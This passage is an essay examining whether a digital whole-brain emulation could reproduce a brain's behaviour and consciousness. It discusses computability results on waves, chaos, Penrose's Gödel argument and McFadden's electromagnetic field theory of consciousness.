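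Researchers can test whether added detail matters by running the same circuit at two levels of detail and comparing the results. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes how this works for single neurons. A detailed model may have thousands of compartments, and modellers can usually merge many of them without changing the cell's responses much. The error grows gradually as they merge more, with no obvious point at which the model suddenly fails, so they have to decide how much error to accept when they choose a level of detail.

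Linssen and Koene warn that individually small errors may add up, as in the genetics of intelligence, where hundreds of variants each have a tiny effect on test scores. Testing one omitted mechanism at a time could therefore give false reassurance, and a better test would remove several together. How much detail is enough may also vary across the brain. An emulation may need micrometre detail in the space between two Purkinje cell axons to capture ephaptic coupling, but very little detail for a hormone that spreads through the whole brain.

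### When cost counts as an objection

The computing resources a process requires are a practical objection to an emulation if three conditions hold: the process affects something the emulation is supposed to do, modellers have no less demanding way to reproduce that effect, and the emulation would need more time, energy or memory than is available. The pairwise field calculation fails the second condition because faster methods exist. Simulating every molecule clearly meets the third, but there is no good evidence that it meets the first two.

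How slowly an emulation can run depends on its purpose. One that runs 100 times slower than real time cannot control a robot in traffic, but it can drive through simulated traffic slowed by the same factor. It could also be useful for research. Someone who wants to live as an emulation and talk to people outside could not do so if each simulated second took 28 hours to compute.

Some computations would need so much hardware and energy that better engineering could never make them feasible. Chirimuuta treats a computation that needs a planet-sized computer and all the sun's energy for a billion years as impossible under the laws of nature. If every adequate digital emulation of a human brain needed that much, nobody would ever build one. That would be a much stronger conclusion than saying emulation takes too many resources today, and it would refute practical computational functionalism.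 It would not refute the theoretical version, which concerns what would happen if the simulation ran.

The same goes for behaviour, because a large number of computable steps is still computable, however much computing power it takes. Needing a lot of computing power also doesn't show that a program would lack consciousness if it ran. A machine made of another material might perform the most demanding steps physically, as Chirimuuta suggests quantum computers could do for some problems. So even if a digital emulation needed too much computing power to be practical, that would not show that only living tissue can do what a brain does.

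## Claims that brain physics cannot be computed at all

Some critics claim that no algorithm could reproduce what a brain does, even with unlimited time and memory. Their arguments draw on a 1981 theorem about waves, on chaos, and on Gödel's theorem in logic.

### Computing a number with endless digits

Voltages and concentrations vary continuously, and most of their possible values have infinitely many digits. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (Boche and Pohl, 2022) illustrates the problem with a capacitor discharging through a resistor. If the voltage starts at 1, it is exp(−t/RC) after time t, where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. When t/RC is a positive rational number, the digits of this voltage never end or repeat, so no computer can write them all out. But a program can compute the voltage as accurately as the user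 wants by adding terms of a standard series until the remaining terms provably sum to less than the allowed error.

Mathematicians call a real number computable if an algorithm can take any error bound and return a fraction within that distance of the number. A function is computable if an algorithm can do the same for its values.

Some numbers fail this test. Suppose we number every possible computer program and define x as the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over every k for which program k eventually stops. The binary digits of x then record which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs. A computer could run the programs side by side and add 2⁻ᵏ whenever program k stopped, so its total would approach x from below. But program 3 might stop after a billion years and add 1/8, and no algorithm can calculate how far the total still is from x.

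### A wave that hides the answer in its slope

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that a wave can start from computable data and develop into something non-computable. Their example obeys the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions:

∂²u/∂t² = c² (∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z²)

Here u is the height of the wave at each place and time, and c is its speed. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) notes that the equation has exactly one solution for their starting data. The later wave is therefore fully determined, but no algorithm can calculate it to every requested precision.

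A simplified version of Boche and Pohl's construction shows how this can happen. Let φ(n) be the number of the nth program to stop when all of them run side by side, and add up infinitely many ripples:

q(s) = Σ 2^(−φ(n)) × sin(ns)/n

The height of this curve is computable, because all the ripples after the mth add up to less than 1/m, so a program can leave them out once m is large enough. The slope at s = 0 is not computable, because each ripple adds 2^(−φ(n)) to it, making the slope exactly x. If program 3 is the trillionth to stop, its ripple is at most an eighth of a trillionth high but still adds an eighth to the slope.

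A wave can turn this slope into a height. Suppose it starts at rest with a height q(r) that depends only on the distance r from a central point, and travels at speed 1. At time t, the height at the centre is

u = q(t) + t × q′(t)

where q′ is the slope of q. Everything that started at distance t arrives together, and the focusing makes the slope matter. If the non-computable slope lies at distance 2π, the height at the centre is non-computable at time 2π. Boche and Pohl also prove that no program can reliably recognise such starting data, so a simulator could not be built to give a warning whenever it met them.

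These unusual starting data have ripples at every scale, however small, and no limit on how abruptly their slope can change. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, a program can estimate it by comparing the heights of two points a distance h apart. The error is at most Mh/2, plus any error caused by inaccuracy in the heights. For M = 1, heights accurate to 0.00000025 at points 0.001 apart give the slope to within 0.001. Knowing a value for M therefore makes the height at the centre computable again.

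### Measuring how close two waves are

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong traced the result to how Pour-El and Richards measured closeness, which was by height alone. Waves with nearly equal heights everywhere can have very different slopes, and so very different heights once they focus. Weihrauch and Zhong's *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (2002) shows that a program can calculate the later heights if it is given the starting wave's heights and slopes to any precision it needs. The calculation also works in Sobolev spaces, which measure the difference between waves by averages, often including the slopes, much as a wave's energy does. The 1981 wave does not contradict this, because no program can compute its slopes.

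Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, concluded that it was very unlikely that anyone could use the 1981 wave to build a machine that outdoes every digital computer. Preparing the wave exactly would mean fixing infinitely many of its properties, and experimenters can guarantee only finitely many. They could match its heights more and more closely, but the resulting waves would not necessarily approach the right one. Matching the slopes as well would solve that problem, but no algorithm can compute those slopes.

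Campero and colleagues cite Pour-El and Richards for the claim that analog computers can solve some equations that digital ones cannot. Weihrauch's analysis suggests that this holds only for an idealised analog computer with infinitely precise inputs.

### Fields and voltages in a brain

Electromagnetic waves obey Maxwell's equations. Selivanova and Selivanov (2013) prove in *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems* that solutions to a broad class of equations, including Maxwell's, are computable. Their proof requires boundaries that add no energy and a known limit on how sharply the starting data vary. Their algorithm divides space and time into a grid, as engineers' simulations do, but the proof gives no useful limit on the algorithm's running time. *Computability theory of generalized functions* reaches a similar result for waves with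 sources, even when the data are too irregular to have a definite value at every point.

The brain's field is easier to handle than a general electromagnetic wave. The quasi-static approximation has no travelling wave to focus, and under it the neurons and their field together obey the ordinary differential equation dx/dt = f(x, G(x)). According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, if f(x, G(x)) is computable and the equation has only one solution, that solution is computable too.

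Some equations describe behavior that cannot be computed, but that behavior looks nothing like a brain's. In 1979 Pour-El and Richards found an equation with many solutions, none of them computable. For some other equations, no algorithm can work out how long a solution lasts before it grows without limit. Membrane voltages, by contrast, stay within a fraction of a volt, and a membrane smooths out rapid ripples in its input instead of magnifying them.

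The firing rule in the fly model raises a small difficulty, because no algorithm can always decide from approximations whether a voltage just reaches the firing threshold or falls slightly short. But real neurons have no perfectly sharp threshold, and their noise makes this distinction irrelevant.

The 1981 theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the brain's field is non-computable. The ripples it requires would continue far below the size of an atom, where a smooth current no longer describes moving charges well. Quantum theory applies at that scale, and Weihrauch reports a proof by Zhong that the future state of a single quantum particle is computable in a sense closely related to measurement. McFadden, who thinks consciousness needs a real field, accepts that a computer can calculate what the field does.

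### Chaos and one brain's exact future

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that nobody can model a brain well enough to emulate it. As Jonathan Simon reconstructs their argument in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), an emulation would need an adequate model of the brain, meaning one whose predictions are accurate enough for its purpose. They hold that no such model exists for fully complex systems, which have changing parts, a constant supply of outside energy, and chaos, among other features. They count brains as fully complex and conclude that emulation is impossible.

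Chaos means that small differences in the starting state grow into large ones. The rule

next x = 4x(1 − x)

is a standard example. The table follows it from two starting values a millionth apart.

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The difference roughly doubles at each step, so after 20 steps the first run no longer helps predict the second. Starting with an error of a trillionth instead of a millionth would delay this by only about 20 more steps. Chaos therefore limits how far ahead anyone can predict from an imperfect measurement. The rule is still computable, because a program given an exact fraction as the starting value can calculate any later step exactly.

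Some questions about such systems are undecidable. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* points out that a physical system can be arranged to work as a computer, and that no algorithm can always predict whether such a system will ever stop. Its state at any given time is still computable. An emulation only needs to calculate the brain's next state and does not have to predict what the brain would do if it lived for ever.

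In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to compute a complex system's dynamics. For a brain, these would include the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. This objection applies only if an emulation needs anything like that much detail. Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable once known. Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) had similarly concluded that their earlier book showed a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one.

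Landgrebe and Smith rely heavily on non-ergodicity, meaning that the average over many cases differs from what happens in one case over time. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. After 100 rounds, the average across all possible outcomes is about 130 times the original stake, but a typical player has only half a per cent of the stake left. They argue that a system trained on past data is unreliable when the process behind the data is non-ergodic. This is a reasonable worry about learning a brain's behaviour from recordings alone, but it applies less to an emulation that calculates each state from the previous one. A few lines of code can simulate the gamble, for example, even though it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such simple examples do not generalise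 to real complex systems.

Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody can adequately model a fully complex system, but disputes that this rules out emulation. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but meteorologists can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, a model might fail to predict one person's choices and still have human-level intelligence. Simon compares such a model to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not copy a human drummer's subtle timing but still made music.

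Emulating a particular person requires more than Simon's comparison does, because the result should have that person's memories, skills and habits as well as intelligence. But it does not have to predict the person's exact future. If a brain is chaotic, the random motion of its molecules would lead it to a different future each time it started from the same state. A copy that made different choices in close cases could therefore still be living a future that the original brain might have had.

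The rule in the table shows why it is more important for such a copy to get the rule right than the exact starting value. For almost any starting value, x spends a third of its time below 0.25 in the long run, so a small error in the starting value changes the sequence but not this pattern. But if the 4 in the rule becomes 3.83, x settles into repeating the same three values. Similarly, an emulation could tolerate small errors in a neuron's voltage at one moment, but not in a channel property that kept the network from having a seizure.

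It is also uncertain how chaotic a healthy brain is. Simon notes in his 2023 review of the book that the brain may instead operate near a critical point, on the border between order and chaos. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that people cope with complex surroundings too well to be relying on computable models. Simon answers that people often cope badly, or use simple rules such as packing both suntan lotion and an umbrella.

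### Gödel's theorem and quantum collapse

Roger Penrose argues that brain physics cannot be computed at all. His argument begins with a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any consistent set of formal rules, F, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Gödel showed how to write a sentence, G, which in effect states that F cannot prove G. If F proved G, it would be proving something false about its own proofs and would be inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

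Penrose, developing an idea of the philosopher John Lucas, argues that a human mathematician can see that G is true, although F cannot prove it. Since this argument applies to any F, he concludes that no set of formal rules, and so no computer program, captures what the mathematician can do.

The weak point is the claim that people can always see that G is true. G is true only if F is consistent, and F can usually prove that G follows from its own consistency, so the mathematician gains an advantage only by knowing that F is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim that knowledge for a short list of familiar axioms, but a program describing a whole brain would be enormous, and nobody could be expected to see whether its rules were consistent. As Simon points out, people might be unable to see the truth of G in every case and still have other abilities that no computer could match, so a failure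 of Penrose's argument would not prove that brains are computable.

Turing objected on different grounds. He said that the argument applies only to a machine that never makes mistakes, and that intelligence does not require infallibility. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* replies that a machine with random errors still cannot compute anything new. This seems to miss Turing's point, since a fallible program could accept many sentences like G and sometimes be wrong, as mathematicians do.

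Penrose looked for the non-computable ingredient in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, but a measurement finds only one of them. Standard theory treats the outcome as random. Penrose proposed that superpositions collapse into a single state by themselves through an effect of space-time, and that this process is non-computable. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this collapse happens in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help give cells their structure. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues, 2025) reviews the combined theory, known as orchestrated objective reduction.

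For Penrose's argument to work, quantum collapse would have to follow some pattern that is neither random nor computable. Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough, because a computer with a random number generator can produce outcomes with the right probabilities, and so give an emulation a future that the brain could have had.

The superposition would also have to survive in a warm, wet brain long enough to affect a neuron. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that it would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule. Hameroff and two colleagues used different assumptions and got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Gassab and colleagues consider the revised figure compatible with processes in neurons, but a single nerve impulse lasts about 10⁻³ seconds, ten times as long as the upper estimate.

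The physicist Lajos Diósi proposed a related form of collapse that would emit radiation. A team led by Sandro Donadi looked for the radiation and ruled that version out. Penrose's version predicts no radiation, so the experiment neither rules it out nor supports it.

Recent work on microtubules has found unexpected quantum effects. Energy travels about 6.6 nanometres along them, further than classical models predict. Under ultraviolet light, more than 100,000 molecules of the amino acid tryptophan can emit light collectively, an effect called superradiance, which may protect cells from ultraviolet damage. Neither finding shows that a collapse is non-computable or that it affects thought. Theorists used ordinary quantum mechanics to model the superradiance on a computer, with up to about 10,000 tryptophans. Gassab and colleagues consider the link between microtubules and cognition speculative.

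### If some brain process were non-computable

Nobody has proved that all physics is computable. David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, but, as Landgrebe and Smith rightly say, this is a conjecture. A non-computable process in the brain is therefore possible, though no evidence so far points to one.

If an uncomputable process in the brain affected behaviour, even a very detailed digital emulation would behave differently from the brain, and adding more detail would not fix this. A program could match any finite stretch of a person's behaviour by looking up responses in a long enough table, but nobody could write that table without already knowing the responses. A program that worked them out from the brain's structure would get some of them wrong.

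A non-digital machine might avoid this error by using the same non-computable process. An ordinary quantum computer would not be enough. Teuscher and Sipper (2002) explain in *Hypercomputation* that at least one standard form can compute only what a digital computer can, although it may be much faster. They add that noise is an obstacle for analog machines meant to compute more than that. The builder would need a device that contained the non-computable process itself. In Penrose's theory, that process is a general feature of physics, so it need not be confined to living cells, and the substrate independence of behaviour would fail only for digital machines.

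## McFadden's claim that the electromagnetic field itself must be present

McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory identifies the conscious mind with part of the brain's electromagnetic field. On this view, a digital computer that only calculated what the field does would lack the thing that is conscious. His argument does not depend on any limit to what computers can calculate.

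### From separate neurons to one field

The theory starts from the binding problem, the question of how information held by many separate neurons becomes one experience. Different neurons respond to colours, lines and movement, but people see whole objects. In *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory*, McFadden (2002) asks readers to imagine replacing the neurons that process a drawing of a triangle with people who signal by shaking hands. One person's handshakes represent the thickness of a line, and another's its angle. The last person in the chain correctly says that it is a triangle, but nobody in the network has seen the triangle. McFadden concludes that a network of neurons would not see it either, and that something else in the brain must hold the whole image.

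McFadden bases this claim on evidence about when neurons fire together. *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain's Electromagnetic Field* (McFadden, 2002) describes an experiment in which monkeys watched two moving bars. The neurons responding to the bars fired in step when the bars moved together like parts of one object, but out of step when they moved in different directions. Other studies have linked synchronous firing to attention and awareness. When neurons fire at unrelated times, their fields mostly cancel, so the brain's overall field mainly reflects the neurons that fire in synchrony. McFadden argues that synchrony accompanies awareness because it gets information into the field. Epileptic seizures seem to contradict this, since they combine strong synchrony with a loss of consciousness, but he replies that the field during a seizure is so regular that it carries very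 little information.

In a later argument, in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's view that information is always physical, and infers that integrated information must be held together in one physical thing. He argues that computers don't meet this requirement. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, but the output appears slightly later, when the inputs may already have changed. A single bit also cannot record what both inputs were. Similarly, by the time a face-recognition program names an actress, its first gates may be working on the next photograph. McFadden calls this integration in time and thinks that networks of neurons work the same way. A field, by contrast, has what he calls integration in space, because at every point and moment it reflects all the surrounding charges, much as a person's weight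 reflects the mass of the whole Earth.

The field also has to act on the brain, or nobody could report what was in it. McFadden proposes that it does so through voltage-sensitive channels in neurons' membranes, which weak fields can affect when a neuron is already close to firing. In 2002 he estimated that fewer than 1 in 100 neurons are close enough at any moment, because the field shifts membrane voltages by at most a millivolt, within a range of about 130 millivolts. He therefore identifies consciousness with only the part of the field whose information reaches the neurons that control movement, including speech, either directly or through memories that a person can report later. He thinks what people call free will is the experience of the field's influence on these neurons, and he regards that influence as fully caused by earlier brain activity.

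McFadden uses the theory to explain why people can walk and whistle at once but cannot hold a conversation while doing long division. Separate groups of neurons can run separate tasks, but everything conscious shares one field, where signals interfere. He also suggests that as neurons became more densely packed, natural selection made some circuits more sensitive to the field, where that helped the animal, and others less sensitive.

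None of this explains why a field should be conscious, so McFadden borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's idea that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. He says that awareness is what information in a field is like from the inside. But the same idea could apply to information in neurons, so McFadden needs the integration argument to explain why only information in the field is conscious.

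### A computer could calculate the iron filings

McFadden illustrates this claim in the 2020 paper with iron filings scattered over a magnet. He says a conventional computer could use Maxwell's equations to calculate where the filings would settle from their starting positions. The magnet's field reaches the same result immediately and everywhere around the magnet, which he describes as an algorithm in space rather than in time.

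McFadden therefore accepts that the computer would get the right answer, but he thinks it lacks a single physical thing in which all the information is present together. The same would be true of a brain emulation that included the equations for the brain's field. Its simulated neurons could fire at the right times and its simulated mouth could say the right words, but on his theory it would not be conscious, because the field itself would not be physically present. He predicts that no computer that works "solely through matter" will ever be conscious, whatever its speed, complexity or design.

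Ordinary computers are full of electromagnetic fields, though. In 2002 McFadden pointed out that a signal travels along a wire as an electromagnetic wave at nearly the speed of light, while the electrons drift at about a millimetre per second. Most transistors also use an electric field to switch current on and off. The presence of a field alone therefore cannot distinguish brains from computers.

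McFadden answers that engineers take great care to stop the fields of different components from interfering with each other. In 2002 he suggested that a supercomputer as complex as a brain might generate a field with some kind of awareness, but that the field would be "mute" because it could not affect what the computer did. He therefore requires a field that both combines information from many sources and influences the system's behaviour. On this basis he excludes toasters, and also television signals, which can only transmit what someone else has put into them.

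### Who does the logic in a field-based gate

To show that fields can compute, McFadden describes an AND gate without wires. Each of two transmitters either oscillates, representing 1, or stays still, representing 0. A receiver somewhere in their combined field applies the AND rule and produces the output. He argues that the computation is spread throughout the field, because the receiver could be anywhere in it.

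Suppose the transmitters oscillate in step and each adds one unit to the field at the receiver. The table shows the total field and the outputs of three gates.

| Input A | Input B | Field at receiver | AND | OR | Exclusive or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The field is the same for all three gates, so the receiver's rule determines which logical operation takes place. A receiver that responds to any field above 1.5 units makes an AND gate, one that responds above 0.5 makes an OR gate, and one that responds only between 0.5 and 1.5 makes an XOR (exclusive-or) gate.

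This does not depend on the simple numbers. Fields add linearly, so the field from both transmitters is the sum of the fields from each one alone. An AND gate has to give 0 for either input alone and 1 for both, but 0 plus 0 is 0. The gate therefore also needs something that responds non-linearly, such as a threshold. In the brain, the neuron's membrane provides the threshold, and it takes time to respond, so the output again comes later than the inputs. McFadden's gate works much like a neuron in the fly model, which adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough.

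McFadden has said that fields could easily perform operations such as Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, and that enough transmitters and receivers could carry out any algorithm. Both claims may be right. A Fourier transform is a linear operation, so a field might well help with it, and the system in the second claim includes the receivers. But even if both are right, the receiver, rather than the field, still performs the logic of an AND gate.

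### What a sum leaves out

Adding fields also loses information. A field of 2 units could come from two sources of 1 each, or from one of 3 and another of −1. McFadden objected that the one-bit output of an ordinary AND gate cannot record its two inputs, but the same is true of the field at a single point and its sources.

McFadden often compares the brain's field to Wi-Fi, which lets people download the same film anywhere in a building. A phone can do this because it follows one coded signal over time, on a known frequency. It could not get the film from the field's strength at one instant, and if a thousand routers broadcast different films on the same frequency at once, it would probably receive none of them.

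McFadden recognised in 2002 that a full description of which neurons are firing is enough to work out the field, but that the field is not enough to identify which neurons produced it. He predicted that two different patterns of firing would feel exactly the same if they produced exactly the same field.

Two decades later, McFadden (2023) used the same fact as evidence for the theory. In *Consciousness*, he notes that EEG, which records the brain's field from the scalp, closely tracks whether people are conscious. He argues that the match should be weaker if consciousness depended on the neurons, because many unconscious patterns of firing could produce the same EEG. But that depends on how often unconscious patterns actually do so. Many combinations of voices could produce the same roar in a football stadium, yet the roar is still a good sign that someone has scored. EEG could likewise be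 a reliable sign of conscious activity in neurons.

McFadden could say that an experience corresponds to the whole pattern of the field, not to its value at one point. The whole pattern contains much more information, but it holds different parts of it in different places, as neurons do. The voltages of all the neurons also exist together at any moment. Since the neurons' states determine the field, the field contains no information about the brain that those states lack.

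McFadden's remaining claim is that a field is one thing, while neurons are many. He argues from physics that the quantum wave of a heavy particle is tiny, so information in matter normally stays inside individual atoms and molecules, while the fields of charged particles spread out and overlap. But he also says that the universe has only one electromagnetic field. If belonging to one field were enough to unify a mind, two people in the same room would share a mind. To explain why they do not, he has to appeal to how strongly different parts of the field interact, but neurons also interact with each other.

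The argument from integration therefore does not show that consciousness needs a field. Consciousness could still be a field, but this argument was McFadden's main reason for thinking that neurons could not be enough.

### How far the field reaches

A neuron's field also weakens with distance. In 2002 McFadden estimated that a single neuron's field would stand out from the random electrical noise in another neuron's membrane, which he put at about 13 microvolts, up to 73 to 77 micrometres away. That range includes about 200 neighbouring cells in a flat layer of cortex. He thought this was probably an underestimate, and in 2020 he gave the figure as about 80 micrometres. A human brain is around 15 centimetres long, nearly 2,000 times that distance.

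The field reaches further when neurons fire in synchrony. If a million neurons at almost the same spot fired together, and their field weakened with the cube of distance, as a distant dipole's does, it would reach roughly 100 times as far as one neuron's, or about 8 millimetres. Electrodes can detect much weaker fields from further away, but McFadden's theory requires the field to influence neurons.

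McFadden's solution is that chains of synchronised neurons relay and boost the information. This makes sense physically, but axons and synapses connect the neurons in these chains. Over long distances, the information would therefore travel from neuron to neuron, which he says cannot unify an experience.

McFadden reports that Susan Pockett, who independently proposed a similar theory, doubted that a field could keep enough structure to affect distant parts of the brain, because it spreads out and smears as it passes through tissue. He replied that the distortion doesn't matter if a given pattern of firing always changes the field at the receiving neuron in the same way. That would be enough for communication, but it only requires the receiver's state to be correlated with the sender's, and McFadden had rejected correlation as too weak when neurons were doing the integrating.

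McFadden's explanation of split-brain patients has also changed. Surgeons have cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In 2020 McFadden accepted that they seem to have two separate consciousnesses and said the cut had removed the relays, leaving information trapped in each half. In *Carving Nature at Its Joints* (2023), he cites newer studies suggesting that their consciousness stays unified, and says the theory predicts this because the brain still has a single field. If the theory can explain both results, neither is strong evidence for it.

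The cerebellum raises another difficulty because it contains more than half the brain's neurons but seems to contribute little or nothing to consciousness. In *Consciousness*, McFadden suggests that its tight folds make its fields cancel out and that evolution reduced its sensitivity to them. Yet some of the clearest evidence that one cell's field affects another comes from the cerebellum's Purkinje cells. Later in 2023, McFadden acknowledged that the cerebellum has local fields of typical strength and said that their information doesn't reach the brain's global field. This is a possible answer, but if fields act mainly over short distances, it is hard to see why the global field should be the one that matters.

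McFadden has a better reply to the objection that power lines and phones ought to disturb people's thoughts. Salty fluid in and around the brain shields it so well that a field of 1,000 volts per metre from a power line produces only about 40 microvolts per metre inside the head. Phone signals penetrate further, but they oscillate far too quickly to interact with brain rhythms.

### Pockett's field does not act

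Pockett also identifies consciousness with patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field, but doubts that these patterns influence neurons. McFadden describes the field in Pockett's theory as "causally inactive". Pockett's doubts came partly from experiments by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, in which electrical activity in the brain began to build up about half a second before people were aware of deciding to move. This suggested that the conscious decision came too late to cause the movement.

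McFadden interprets the results differently. He thinks only a few neurons take part at first, so their field is too weak to affect other neurons. As more join in, the field becomes strong enough to encourage or prevent the movement, which is when the person becomes aware of the intention. The field is still a cause of the action, although it has earlier causes itself.

A model that omits the brain's electromagnetic field should mispredict behaviour if McFadden is right, but not if Pockett is. On either theory, a digital computer running the finished model would lack consciousness, because neither the brain's field nor an equivalent would be physically present.

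McFadden objects that Pockett's version makes consciousness a "ghost in the machine". If the field never affects neurons, it cannot be why people say they are conscious. He imagines a transmitter that produces the same field as the brain of someone seeing a red apple. On Pockett's theory, he argues, the transmitter itself might experience the apple, but a person nearby would have nothing to report unless the field could affect that person's neurons.

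McFadden's theory avoids this problem for human brains because the field helps cause the reports. But the problem arises again for digital emulations, which could calculate the field's influence and produce the same reports without a conscious field.

### Four proposed tests

McFadden presents the theory as testable, and *Consciousness* describes two experiments on brains. The first would change when neurons fire but not how often. People looking at a drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces tend to switch between the two. McFadden predicts that a viewer would switch if experimenters used light to shift the timing of the relevant neurons so that one group's fields cancelled while the other's added up. He says that all theories based on neurons predict the opposite.

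This claim is too strong, because timing also matters at ordinary synapses. Pulses that arrive together can make a neuron fire when the same pulses spread out in time would not. A switch from seeing faces to seeing a vase might therefore come from the synapses. The experiment could be evidence for the field's role only if researchers found a way to change the field without changing what the synapses did.

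The second experiment comes closer to this. Researchers would apply a field with the same strength and structure as the brain's own but the opposite phase, so that the two cancelled. McFadden suggests doing this in live animals and measuring how much their behaviour changed, to indicate how far consciousness controls it. If the field really did cancel the brain's own and behaviour did not change at all, that would count against his theory but not Pockett's. A large change would show that the field matters to behaviour and that emulations should include it. It would not show that the field is conscious, because cancelling it would also change when neurons fired, and a defender of neuron-based theories could attribute the change in the animal's consciousness to the altered firing.

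The two other tests involve computers. McFadden says that his theory would be immediately refuted if a conventional computer were shown to be conscious. In 2020 he expected a test within about a decade, once computers matched his estimate of the brain's processing speed, a billion billion calculations per second. In 2002 he had proposed a more specific experiment, in which computer X would generate a complex field and computer Y would take in and use the information from that field. The theory predicts that Y would be conscious and X would not.

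The predictions are hard to check because both tests need a way to tell whether a machine is conscious, which McFadden admits is a thorny problem. If Y described its experiences and X did not, that might only show that the field had changed Y's behaviour.

### Intelligence in 2023 and in 2025

McFadden has been less consistent about what computers can do than about whether they are conscious. In January 2023 he separated intelligence from consciousness and called intelligence "substrate independent". He said neurons, electronic circuits and even insect colonies could have it, with or without consciousness. But *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, published in June 2025, describes general intelligence as a gift of consciousness and concludes that conventional computers cannot have it.

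The statements may be compatible if McFadden meant only specialised intelligence in 2023. He had already linked general intelligence to conscious minds in 2020. The 2025 claim is still much bolder than the claim about consciousness, because it concerns what machines can do. If it were true, no conventional digital computer could match everything a brain does.

It also fits badly with the iron filings. If a computer can calculate what a field does, it can calculate how the brain's field would change the firing of neurons, and use the result to control a robot in the same way. McFadden would need to show that this takes too much computation or that the field does something no computer can calculate, and he argues for neither. He does suggest that fields might help explain why the brain uses so little energy, but this is an argument about efficiency.

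McFadden's examples of general intelligence include interpreting a line of war poetry, seeing what is wrong with a drawing of an impossible triangle and getting a rope out of the spokes of a bicycle wheel. Most people find these tasks much easier than the problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, the month after the paper appeared, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, running on conventional computers, each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. The problems required long written proofs, but they did not test whether a machine could handle a real rope and wheel.

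McFadden could reply that competition mathematics is a specialised skill, but each such result makes it harder to argue that general intelligence requires a conscious field. If he gave up that argument, he would return to his 2023 position, and his claim about consciousness would not be affected.

### A computer with a working field

The 2025 paper proposes a machine that would meet McFadden's requirements, a hybrid digital-field computer with three layers:

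1. **A digital layer** of logic gates and neural networks would process information much as present computers do, while also generating electromagnetic fields.
2. **A field layer** would combine these fields, letting them reinforce or cancel one another. It might use antennas inside the circuits and materials that guide electromagnetic waves.
3. **An interaction layer** would let the combined field influence the gates, for example through transistors sensitive to it.

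In the brain, by comparison, neurons generate the field, their signals interfere in it, and the result affects when neurons fire. McFadden calls the design very sketchy and lists unsolved problems. Outside signals could disrupt the field, nobody has a method for training such a machine, and it might need a body to reason as people do. He suggests that engineers could also evolve field-sensitive circuits and cites Thompson's chip as a possible accidental example.

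McFadden says the theory predicts this machine would be conscious. It would contain no living cells, so he accepts the material independence of consciousness and rejects only the digital kind. He took the same position in 2002, when he wrote that a robot could have experiences if its brain included an integrated field that helped to drive its actions.

This separates him from critics who think consciousness requires life or metabolism. It also means his theory would not rule out every kind of conscious brain emulation. Engineers might build hardware whose physical field had the same structure as a particular brain's field and affected the artificial neurons in the same way. That would be far harder than running the equations on an ordinary computer, and McFadden does not say how closely the artificial field would have to match the original.

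### Field theories in the Digital Consciousness Model

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) gives one estimate of how much weight such theories deserve. The model combines 13 views of what indicates consciousness, called stances. Under one of them, "Field mechanisms", having integrated electromagnetic fields that affect a system's cognition counts as evidence of consciousness. This description fits McFadden's theory better than Pockett's, although the paper cites both. It describes electromagnetic field theories as speculative and highly controversial.

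For each stance, the model starts with a 1 in 6 probability that a system is conscious and adjusts it using experts' judgements about more than 200 possible signs of consciousness. For the large language models of 2024, the median result on the field stance was 0.02, tied for the lowest of the 13 stances with one based on similarity to living things. The highest was 0.57, on a stance that emphasises complex cognition. The drop from 1 in 6 to 0.02 means that, on the field stance, the evidence was about ten times as likely if the language models were not conscious as if they were.

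The model also covered ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which scored no more than 0.03 on any stance. The abilities that language models have gained since ELIZA therefore made almost no difference on the field stance. Humans and chickens both ended above 1 in 6 on every stance.

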